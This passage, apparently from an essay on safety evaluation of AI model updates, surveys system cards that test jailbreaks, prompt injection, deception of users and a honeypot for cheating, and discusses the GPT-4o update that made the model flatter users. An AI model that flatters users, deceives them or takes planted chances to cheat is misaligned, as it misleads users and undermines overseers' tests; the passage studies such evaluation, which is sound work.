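| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | Update | Disallowed content, mental health, behaviour with users under 18 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 7 October 2026 | Update | Jailbreaks over several messages, obeying restrictions, deceiving users |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, 26 October 2026 | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card | Harmful requests to agents, prompt injection, respecting warnings |
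| GPT-6.2, 17 November 2026 | New system card | Biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, AI self-improvement, safeguards |

(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. Prompt injection hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page.)

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on each severe risk the company tracks and another on how it models threats. GPT-6.2 therefore received an assessment that many people would associate with a new generation of models, although its version number suggests a smaller update. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra reached the company's higher threshold for cybersecurity, which may be why it assessed the next Astra model afresh.

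OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both cover mental health, hallucinations, and whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. Repeating the same tests in October made the updates easier to compare. The addendum also covers a honeypot, a planted opportunity to cheat that a well-behaved model should decline.

Settings also vary within a single report. In its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. That is a sensible way to divide a limited budget. Kaplan's experiment with a small Qwen model gives another reason to test safety at low reasoning, because turning reasoning off revealed far more bad behaviour. But people who choose the highest setting get the model's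 full capability, while OpenAI measured its refusals at the lowest. A small sample of safety tests at the highest setting would show whether the difference matters.

### Updates that nobody hears about

These cases can't show how often light checks miss a fault. GPT-6.1 Astra was unusual enough to make international news, but an update seldom gets public attention if it passes a light check and causes no obvious trouble, or if its developer quietly repairs it before release.

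The known faults are also ones that users tend to notice. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025, and any of them could see that it had started to flatter them. If an update had instead made GPT-4o better at planning a chemical attack, almost nobody would have come across the change, and anyone exploiting it would have had no reason to report it. Users' complaints therefore provide little evidence about the dangers that full evaluations are mainly meant to detect.

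The number of updates is uncertain, and so is the share that are faulty. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year and withdrew one, but that doesn't mean that a fifth of updates are faulty or that the other four were sound. Developers could estimate the share of faulty updates by randomly auditing their light checks, and publish every result, including those that reveal no problems.

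Outsiders can't test updated models on developers' behalf, partly because they may not know that a model has changed. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had said too little about the changes in its release notes. If the new version had been only slightly more flattering than the old one, users might never have learned about the update.
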